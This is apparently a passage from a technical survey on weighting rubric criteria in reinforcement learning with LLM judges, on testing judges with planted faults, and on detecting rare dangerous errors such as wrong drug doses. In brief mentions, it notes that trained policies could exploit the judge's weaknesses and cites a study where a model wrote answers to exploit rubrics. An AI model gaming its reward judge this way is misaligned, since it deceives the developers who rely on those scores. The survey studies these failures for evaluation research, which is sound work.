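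Huang and colleagues checked whether the new weights lowered performance on easy criteria. They counted a criterion as easy if the untrained model scored above 8.5 on it and as hard if it scored below 5. Compared with fixed weights, the new weights raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 percentage points for all three models, on both general and scientific prompts. On easy criteria, the pass rate fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on general prompts and rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on scientific ones, so there was no general decline. But these are averages over many criteria, and a rise in dangerous doses from 1% to 2% would hardly change them.

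One of their baselines, Veto, uses hard rules as a gate on the reward, so good scores on other criteria can't make up for breaking a rule. Policies trained with it averaged 3.3 to 4.3 points lower on six benchmarks of general ability than those trained with equal weights. A veto seems a natural way to protect a safety criterion, but these benchmarks don't test whether it prevents more violations.

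Hard rules are easier to use in a benchmark, where no policy has to learn from the score. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, which has 101 tasks and 129 criteria at four levels of importance. To pass a task, an agent's spreadsheet must have the right final figures and no more than a set number of violations at each level. A violation counts the same however rarely agents commit it. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

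The tolerance for a few violations allows for the judge's false alarms. If a judge had a false alarm rate of 1% on each of 100 criteria and its errors were independent, a flawless spreadsheet would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A strict veto on many safety criteria would have the same problem, so it would need a judge with a very low false alarm rate.

### Difficulty and discrimination that follow the policy

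Yazdani and colleagues' own method, Rubric Response Theory, estimates the overall quality of each rollout from its full pattern of verdicts instead of adding up weighted criteria, and uses that estimate as the reward. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. The method adjusts these predictions to the new verdicts after each training step, so a criterion's predicted difficulty can fall as the policy improves.

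Predicting from the text helps because pass rates from eight rollouts are imprecise. The correlation between pass rates from two separate sets of eight rollouts was at least 0.94 over all criteria, but only about 0.71 for criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%. The many criteria that nearly always or nearly never passed raised the first figure, much as constant verdicts raise the agreement between judges.

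In this method, an unexpected verdict counts for more than an expected one. The model replaces the logistic curve of the earlier formulas with the cumulative normal distribution. Near a given quality level, the best weight for a verdict is proportional to:

a × φ(u) / [P(1 − P)]

Here a is the discrimination, P is the chance of meeting the criterion, and φ(u) is the height of the normal curve at the point that corresponds to P. The expression equals 1.60a when P is 50% and 2.69a when P is 99%. If two criteria have equal discrimination, the one that 99% of average rollouts meet therefore gets 1.7 times the weight of the one that half of them meet, whereas DIVA would give it a small fraction of the other's weight.

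In the earlier group with the dangerous dose and the summary, if both criteria have a discrimination of 1, and an average answer has a 99% chance of meeting the dose criterion and a 50% chance of meeting the summary criterion, the dangerous answer gets an advantage of −1.34. But the network may learn that dangerous doses also occur in otherwise excellent answers and lower the dose criterion's discrimination. At a discrimination of 0.2 and the lowest difficulty that the network can assign, the dangerous answer's advantage rises to about +0.6. The dose criterion's influence then depends on how well it predicts overall quality, not on how serious the fault is.

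Yazdani and colleagues also use the model to save judge calls by applying only the most informative criteria. With equal discriminations, a criterion with a 99% pass rate provides about a ninth of the information of one with a 50% pass rate, so the system would select it among the last. Skipping a criterion, unlike giving it a low weight, can hide a fault completely, because the judge may never apply the criterion to the dangerous answer. Judging half of the criteria cut judge requests by 49% on medical and science questions. Average scores stayed within 0.1 points of plain GRPO with the full rubric, but they can't show which faults the judge stopped checking for.

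When all criteria were judged, the method beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points for the main policy, Qwen3.5-4B, but the differences for two other policies were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues also divided the medical and science criteria into four bands each, according to how often the untrained policy failed them. The gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands. The exception was one of the two bands with failure rates below 25%, which are the bands that would contain rare faults.

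### Weights based on the judge's confidence

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight verdicts by how confident the judge seems to be. They ask the judge the same question with six differently worded prompts, take the majority verdict, and count an even split as "met". To convert the split into a weight, they use about 2,000 verdicts with known correct answers. The error of each is the distance between the share of prompts that returned "met" and the correct answer, 0 or 1. The weight of a new verdict is approximately:

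weight = share of calibration errors at least as large as the new verdict's error would be if the majority were right

This weight is a conformal p-value, a measure of how unusual a new case is among calibration cases. It assumes that the new case and the calibration cases come from the same population. A unanimous verdict always gets the maximum weight of 1, even if it is wrong, because every calibration error is at least zero.

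Suppose six prompts judge an answer containing a dangerous dose against a rubric with five criteria. All six return "met" on four criteria, but on the dose criterion, four return "unmet" and two return "met". If 10% of the calibration errors are 1/3 or larger, the dose verdict gets a weight of 0.1. The answer's score is then 4/4.1, or 0.98, compared with 0.80 under equal weights. If all six prompts returned "met" on the dose, the score would be 1. The method therefore works well when the danger is blatant and every prompt returns "unmet", but it gives little weight to a correct "unmet" verdict when the danger is subtle and the prompts disagree.

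Pan and colleagues prove that the probability of a verdict being both correct and given a weight of at most α is no more than α. This limits how often correct verdicts lose their influence overall, but it does little to protect rare ones. If correct warnings about dangerous doses make up less than 1% of all verdicts, every one of them could have a weight of 0.01 without violating the bound. Pan and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees a low weight for wrong verdicts.

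The formula should favour checks of format, since the weight rises with agreement. Pan and colleagues describe such checks as typically clear-cut, and criteria about tone or helpfulness as harder to judge. Their results compare benchmarks and judges, not types of criterion, so they don't directly show how large this effect is. Confidence weighting predicted human preferences better than equal weights did on all five benchmarks and with all three main judges. For each judge, the relative gain was smallest on RubricBench, which deliberately includes misleading surface features. This hints at the effect, but only weakly, because accuracy on RubricBench was already the highest of the five under equal weights, which left less room to improve.

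The training results suggest that the method teaches more than format. A policy based on Qwen 3 8B correctly answered 65.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions after training with these weights, and 55.1% after training with equal weights. Neither result concerns safety. Pan and colleagues warn that the policy's responses may drift from the calibration data during training, and suggest recalibrating periodically.

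### The reliability gate in RAR²

*RAR²* leaves the weights unchanged and only includes or excludes a criterion within a particular group. A single verdict per rollout can't separate real differences from noise, so Yin and colleagues collect five verdicts on each of 16 rollouts.

For each criterion, the method counts how many of the five verdicts on each rollout are positive. It then fits a model with two parameters, the average pass rate and the intraclass correlation, φ. The model assumes that each rollout has its own chance of passing and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. From the Spearman–Brown formula, stable differences between rollouts account for at least half the variance of the averaged verdicts when:

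φ ≥ 1 / (K + 1)

K is the number of verdicts per rollout, so with five verdicts the boundary is 1/6. The method keeps a criterion if the probability that φ exceeds this boundary, given the counts, is at least 0.55. Retained criteria keep their original weights relative to one another.

Several exceptions keep criteria that would otherwise fail. The method retains any criterion whose weight reaches a set level, which would protect the dose criterion if it had a heavy weight. It skips the gate if fewer than three rollouts have complete verdicts, and restores all the criteria if no positively weighted one survives. It also keeps a criterion when the counts are uninformative. Without this last exception, a criterion with no evidence would fail the gate, because the prior favors low correlations. Before any verdicts arrive, the probability that φ exceeds 1/6 is (5/6)⁴, or 48%.

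Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on medical, financial, legal and other professional tasks. Compared with plain rubric rewards, the gate raised the average test score from 30.6 to 33.7 for the smaller model and from 43.9 to 47.5 for the larger one, gains of 3.1 and 3.7 points. It also beat POW3R by 1.6 and 1.9 points. The plain version averaged five verdicts too, so the gains don't come from extra judging. The table shows what happened when they changed the gate for the smaller model:

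| Test set | No gate | Random removal | Stricter gate (0.70) | Default gate (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| PRBench, standard | 39.6 | 38.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| PRBench, hard | 18.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| OneMillion-Bench, global | 23.6 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| OneMillion-Bench, Chinese | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |

Random removal discarded criteria at the same rate as the default gate but lowered every score, so it matters which criteria are removed. It also fixed the removed criteria for each prompt before training, while the gate decides again for each group, so some of the damage may come from removing criteria permanently. The stricter gate discarded 25.8% of the criteria on HealthBench and about 12% on the other two benchmarks, and every score was lower than with no gate. A looser threshold of 0.40 removed less than 2% and gained at most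 0.6 points.

The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers, so the policies could have learned to exploit its weaknesses. A blind comparison by human experts makes this less likely to be the main explanation for the results. The experts preferred the gated policy's answer for 72 of 100 medical questions and the other answer for 9. For 100 financial and legal questions, the counts were 79 and 18.

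In a separate comparison, three experts checked the verdicts used in training. Their agreement with the main judge on PRBench was 72.2% without the gate and 95.9% with it. In the gated version, experts could also decide that a criterion shouldn't count for an answer. Disagreements over pass or fail fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%. But the gate removed only about 15% of the items and doesn't change the remaining verdicts, so by itself it could have lowered that figure only to about 13%. Something else must differ between the two comparisons, so the 95.9% is weak evidence for the gate.

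Stability alone would also have been a poor basis for choosing the judge's settings, because greedy decoding, the most stable option, reduced agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### How the gate treats rare faults

Yin and colleagues claim that the gate doesn't penalize rare but consistently judged faults, because its condition, φ ≥ 1/6, doesn't contain the pass rate. But when there are false alarms, φ (the intraclass correlation) falls as triggers become rarer. For the poor judge from the earlier model, φ is 0.22 at a trigger rate of 1% and 0.14 at 0.5%, so the judge passes at the first rate and fails at the second, with the boundary at about 0.66%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Even the good judge falls below 1/6 when fewer than about 0.21% of the answers are dangerous. Without false alarms, both judges would pass at any low trigger rate.

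Those figures describe a large population, however, and the gate sees only one group of 16. A single dangerous answer makes up 6.25% of such a group, however rare dangerous answers are elsewhere. The table shows the probability that φ is at least 1/6 for several patterns of flags, calculated from Yin and colleagues' model without the exceptions:

| Flags in one group of 16 rollouts | Probability that φ ≥ 1/6 | Result at 0.55 |
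|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | Kept |
| One flag on one rollout | 0.47 | Removed |
| Two flags on the same rollout | 0.68 | Kept |
| Three on one rollout and one on another | 0.76 | Kept |
| Five on the same rollout | 0.99 | Kept |

This is better for rare faults than the population figures suggest. If the judge flags a dangerous answer at least twice in five attempts and raises few false alarms in that group, the criterion keeps its full weight. When dangerous answers are rare, a single flag among 80 verdicts is usually a false alarm, so removing the criterion is reasonable in that case. Pooling the verdicts from many prompts before applying the gate would lose this advantage.

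The gate works less well for faults that are both rare and hard to see. Suppose the judge flags a misplaced decimal point 20% of the time. If it grades the answer five times, it has a 33% chance of never flagging the error and a 41% chance of flagging it once. If there are no other flags, the policy gets no signal in the first case, and the gate removes the criterion in the second. Protecting heavily weighted criteria would keep it in the second case, but one flag would lower the answer's score on that criterion by only a fifth.

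### Rare violations and average scores

None of the breakdowns described here isolates criteria for rare safety faults. *RAR²* divides its results by professional domain and difficulty, and Pan and colleagues divide theirs by benchmark and judge. Huang and colleagues group criteria by the untrained model's scores, and Yazdani and colleagues group them by how often that model fails them. The last two come closest, but their easy groups mix criteria for rare safety faults with routine requirements that most answers meet.

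An overall score is too coarse to detect changes in rare, dangerous errors. Suppose each rubric has 15 equally weighted criteria, one of them about the dose, and a new weighting rule raises the rate of dangerous doses from 1% to 2%. The average score falls by 0.07 points. On HealthBench, the scores of the smaller *RAR²* model had a standard deviation of 0.28 points between training runs, so the change would be too small to detect. A gain of 3 points in the overall score could easily hide a much larger increase in dangerous doses.

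Measuring the dose criterion separately would take a larger test than these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,300 answers from each policy to questions where the criterion applies, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. The HealthBench test set in *RAR²* had 1,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, so any one safety criterion would apply to only some of them.

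## Calibration samples built to trigger a criterion

Finding dangerous answers in ordinary traffic takes a very large sample, but a developer can also make them. They copy an answer that gives a safe dose, change "500 mg" to "5,000 mg" in the copy, and have the judge grade both versions. The judge should mark the criterion "met" for the original and "unmet" for the copy. If it gives both the same verdict, it is wrong about one of them, even if it repeats those verdicts every time.

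Planted faults test whether the judge can detect a problem, not how often the problem occurs in real answers. A good judge would flag a lethal dose planted in an answer about hospital parking, but the developer has to look at real answers to find out whether the criterion is trivial for the parking chatbot.

### Changing a response and watching the verdict

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a suite of automated tests for judges, makes both kinds of edit discussed earlier. Some edits reverse the meaning of a response, which should change the verdict, and others change only its formatting, wording or length, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

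In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried the first kind on HealthBench. For each of 493 criteria, a language model wrote one response to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. The judge was a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and some pairs may have been faulty despite a manual check, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

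Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers that saw only the text of a criterion, and these predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This could be because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But a judge that reacts mainly to a criterion's wording will give almost every response the same verdict, and its low variance will look like reliability.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, made smaller edits. They started with a response that met every criterion, changed just enough to violate one, and rechecked the result against all the other criteria. If any other verdict had changed, they revised or discarded the edit. On the 1,498 responses with a single violation, two judges identified that violation and no other 26.8% and 33.9% of the time. Even a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate on each of ten other criteria would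 score only 33% on this measure if its errors were independent, so a developer should measure misses and false alarms separately.

Separating the results by kind of fault also helps. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of medical AI agents. The benchmark's original grader detected 91% of them but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. A majority of the language-model judges caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The original grader also missed skipped checks in unmodified runs, though rarely. In nine of the 587 unmodified runs it had accepted (1.5%), the agent had rightly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified this.

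### Faults that suit the criterion

An edit is a useful test only if it triggers the criterion. In *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications*, Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues (2024) describe a two-part check for AgentEval, one of the rubric generators in the PReMISE comparison. They first had GPT-4 score solutions to 120 mathematics problems 50 times and removed criteria whose scores varied too much between runs. On its own, this step would keep any criterion that always gave the same verdict. They then deleted 25% of the sentences in each solution and checked whether the scores fell, which they did for most criteria, including clarity and completeness.

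The second step could expose a constant criterion, but deleting sentences mainly tests completeness. Deleting sentences from a medical answer would often remove the dose but rarely create a dangerous one, so an unchanged verdict on the dose criterion would not show that the criterion is constant. *MAWILE* (2026), a more recent workbench for testing judges, specifies where each type of edit applies, how the verdict should respond, and how to validate the result.

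*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that generates edits for a particular scoring criterion and checks that each edit does what it should. The system found weaknesses in judges in all five domains studied, including toxicity and professionalism, where the Judge Reliability Harness found none. For faithfulness to a source, its ranking of 11 judges had a rank correlation of 0.852 with the ranking from human-labelled data, compared with 0.100 for the harness. A judge can therefore pass a general test suite while a particular criterion remains untested.

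### Defects planted in the rubric

The criteria can also be at fault. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics. They damaged the rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting a criterion, merging two into one, or replacing a requirement with a keyword check. For each version, they calculated 17 measures from the rubric's text, including how many simulated experts considered each criterion essential.

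In the 480 versions with about half of the criteria damaged, a simple classifier identified the kind of defect from these measures 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same versions and the 60 undamaged rubrics, was right 56.7% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because it was given the change in each measure from the undamaged version, while Claude saw only one version at a time.

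Claude's mistakes show why a test needs sound examples as well as faulty ones. Claude recognized every rubric that graded the wrong objective, so it would have had a perfect score on a test containing only those rubrics. But only a third of the rubrics it put in that category belonged there, and it recognized just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

Aich and colleagues use impostor criteria for a similar purpose. When simulated experts rate how well a rubric's criteria fit the task, they also rate criteria from a neighbouring field, generic statements about quality and unrelated requirements. The rubric's own criteria have to score clearly above these impostors, because a high rating for "does not recommend a dangerous dose" means little if the experts rate "is well written" just as highly.

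These measures use only the text of the rubric. They can show that a dose criterion belongs in it, but not that a judge will recognize a dangerous dose. They can also show how little a correct verdict might affect the score. In the original 60 rubrics, a response that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would still keep 95% of the score on average.

### Vacuous passes in software verification

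Engineers who verify hardware and software have dealt with untested rules for decades. In model checking, a program tests a rule against every state that a system can reach. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule only because the rule never applies, which engineers call a vacuous pass. The paper quotes Beer and colleagues, who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

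*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a later definition, under which a pass is vacuous if some part of the rule has no effect on the outcome. A developer can apply this idea by replacing "a dangerous dose" in the criterion with "a dose in Roman numerals" and rerunning the judge. If no verdict changes, the sample has not tested the words about danger.

The parallel is not exact, because a model checker can prove that no request ever occurs, making the rule trivial for that system, while a developer with 500 clean answers can only put an upper limit on the trigger rate. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes, but *Bounded Loops* reports that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that people apply to AI agents.

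### How many triggers a sample needs

Medical researchers face the same sampling problem when they evaluate a test for a rare disease. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula by Buderer:

n = z² × s(1 − s) / (L² × p)

Here s is the expected sensitivity, L is the acceptable margin of error, p is the trigger rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Without p, the formula gives the number of triggering answers needed. This number is largest when s is 0.5, so a developer with no estimate of the sensitivity can use that value. Measuring sensitivity to within 0.1 then takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 triggering answers. At a trigger rate of 1%, finding that many takes about 9,600 ordinary answers. At the earlier estimate of $60 per expert judgment, labelling them all would cost nearly $600,000, compared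 with less than $6,000 for 96 answers.

If the developer expects a sensitivity of 0.9, about 35 triggers are enough, though the formula is only approximate for small samples and for rates close to 1. Different kinds of fault need separate samples, since a judge may catch one kind and miss another. The developer also needs about 380 harmless answers to measure a false alarm rate of about 1% to within one percentage point.

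Besides planting faults, another way to get enough triggers is to select the real answers most likely to contain the fault, then correct for the selection. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for money laundering, keeping every illicit transaction in a test set but only two legitimate ones for each illicit one. It then weights each legitimate transaction by one divided by its chance of selection to estimate performance on the full set.

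The money-laundering data already had labels, but the developer has to search for dangerous doses. Suppose there are 10,000 real answers. A pharmacist reads all 600 that contain an unusually large number and 400 chosen at random from the other 9,400, so each of the 400 represents 23.5 answers. The pharmacist finds 80 dangerous answers in the first group and one in the second. The estimated total is 80 + 23.5, or about 104 dangerous answers, a trigger rate of 1.0%.

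If the judge flags 72 of the 80 and misses the one in the second group, it has caught 72 of 81, or 89%. Weighting counts that one miss as 23.5 answers, which lowers the figure to 72 of 103.5, or 70%. Because the whole difference comes from a single answer, the 70% is very imprecise. But the unweighted 89% gives little weight to the kinds of fault that can't be found by searching for large numbers.

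### From the test back to ordinary use

Suppose the developer takes 200 safe answers and plants a blatant overdose in copies of 100 of them and a misplaced decimal point in copies of the other 100. The judge flags 99 of the blatant overdoses, 40 of the misplaced decimal points and one of the 200 originals. It therefore judges 69.5% of the faulty copies and 99.5% of the originals correctly, or 84.5% of all 400 answers.

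The 84.5% applies only to a population in which half the answers are dangerous. For ordinary use, the developer weights the two figures by the real trigger rate, p:

agreement in ordinary use = p × agreement on triggering responses + (1 − p) × agreement on other responses

At a trigger rate of 1%, this gives 99.2%. The same formula works for agreement between two judges or between two runs of one judge. It doesn't work for kappa, which the developer has to recalculate from the reweighted counts.

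The judge is expected to be right 99.2% of the time, but like the earlier agreement figures, this figure hardly reflects missed doses, so it doesn't replace the two separate rates.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to planted faults is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with contradictions inserted by a language model. The researchers acknowledge that unnatural wording could give the contradictions away, and every system did worse on real mistakes.

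Faults can also look natural one at a time but lack variety as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the faulty programs written by a language model for students' work and rated the artificial errors more plausible than the real ones. But two types of logical error accounted for 68% of the artificial programs, while 28% of the students' programs fell outside the named categories. A developer who asks a language model for dangerous doses may likewise get the same few textbook mistakes.

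A developer can avoid unnatural wording by leaving the answer unchanged and editing the source or the question. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) rewrites the source passages behind a human answer so that the answer is no longer faithful to them. Similarly, a developer could keep an answer that gives a normal adult dose and change the patient in the question to a small child.

Weaker models may also supply faults that are more natural, since their dangerous answers would be real mistakes, though an expert would have to find them. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare answers from a strong and a weak model and discard criteria that favour the weak one. They also split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses meet, because they consider it too broad. This step suits rare faults less well. All eight responses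 would usually meet the dose criterion, and splitting it would not produce a dangerous answer to test it on.

A planted fault may also turn out not to be a fault. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had cut off one model's texts, which the usual statistical checks missed but reading the texts revealed. In Qin, Xie and colleagues' *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a model wrote answers to exploit 45 rubrics, and a verifier decided which answers made claims the evidence didn't support. The measured rate of successful attacks was 33.3% with one verifier setup and 75.6% with another, on the same rubrics, answers and scores. PReMISE's deliberately violating responses depend on a verifier in the same way. A dose is easier to check because a pharmacist can set the safe limit before anyone plants the fault.

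A bad result is therefore more conclusive than a good one, as with red-team data. If the judge misses 60 of 100 planted decimal-point errors that are real and should have been easy to spot, it is unlikely to do better on errors that occur naturally.

### When the trigger rate is unknown or changes

Reweighting requires the real trigger rate, which the developer may not know. They can estimate it from the share of answers that the judge flags, m, by rearranging the earlier formula for that share:

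p = (m − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects reported rates in this way, after estimating the judge's accuracy separately on the two classes of calibration responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is close to zero, meaning the judge flags triggering and other responses at almost the same rate. In one of its case studies, several corrected estimates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

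Suppose the judge flags 100 of the first 5,000 answers in the chronic-pain service, or 2%. With s = 0.695 and f = 0.005 from the planted test, the estimated trigger rate is 2.2%. But f is based on one false alarm in 200, which is compatible with an actual rate of almost 3%. At that rate, all 100 flags could be false.

Reading the flagged answers removes this uncertainty. Suppose the pharmacist confirms that 76 of them are dangerous. The 5,000 answers contain about 77 dangerous ones if natural faults are as easy to catch as the blatant overdoses, but about 190 if they are as hard to catch as the misplaced decimal points, in which case the judge has missed 114. The trigger rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.8%, even before allowing for sampling error.

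Other methods look for rare failures directly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling. It learns which inputs tend to make a model fail, samples more of them, and reweights the results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples under conditions that make failures more frequent. When this procedure reproduced few of the natural failures, the importance-sampling estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure dominated the result. Planted or amplified faults therefore can't replace a random sample of real answers.

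If only the trigger rate changes, the developer can keep the judge's two error rates and reweight them. If a new model or a new group of patients also changes the mix of faults, the developer needs to re-estimate the judge's sensitivity. A rising flag rate can be a warning, but only of faults the judge detects.

### Deciding about the dose criterion

The pharmacist looks for the others by reading 300 randomly chosen answers from the 4,900 that the judge did not flag, and finds four dangerous ones, all with misplaced decimal points. That rate implies about 65 missed answers among the 4,900, with a 95% range of roughly 18 to 166. The service's trigger rate is therefore about 2.8%, and the judge flags only about half of the dangerous answers.

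The criterion has now been tested, and it isn't trivial in this service. The judge applies it reliably to blatant overdoses but not to misplaced decimal points. Since a missed overdose could kill someone, the developer keeps the criterion and adds a program that compares every dose with the published maximum. They then repeat the test with new planted faults, because a fix could work on the old ones and fail on others.

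The same reasoning applies to other criteria:

| Triggers found or planted | Correct verdicts on them | Cost of a miss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in a large expert-read sample, and no plausible way for one to occur | Not needed | Any | Trivial in this population: delete it |
| None or only a few | Too few to tell | Low | Untested: leave it out of rankings, but keep it for later use |
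| None or only a few | Too few to tell | High | Untested: plant faults before relying on it |
| About 100 of each kind | Nearly all | Any | Reliable for these kinds of fault: keep it for safety checks, even if its verdicts are constant in ordinary use |
| About 100 of each kind | Many wrong | Low | Unreliable: rewrite or drop it |
| About 100 of each kind | Many wrong | High | Unreliable: keep the requirement and add another check |

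How many wrong verdicts are too many depends on the trigger rate as well as the cost.
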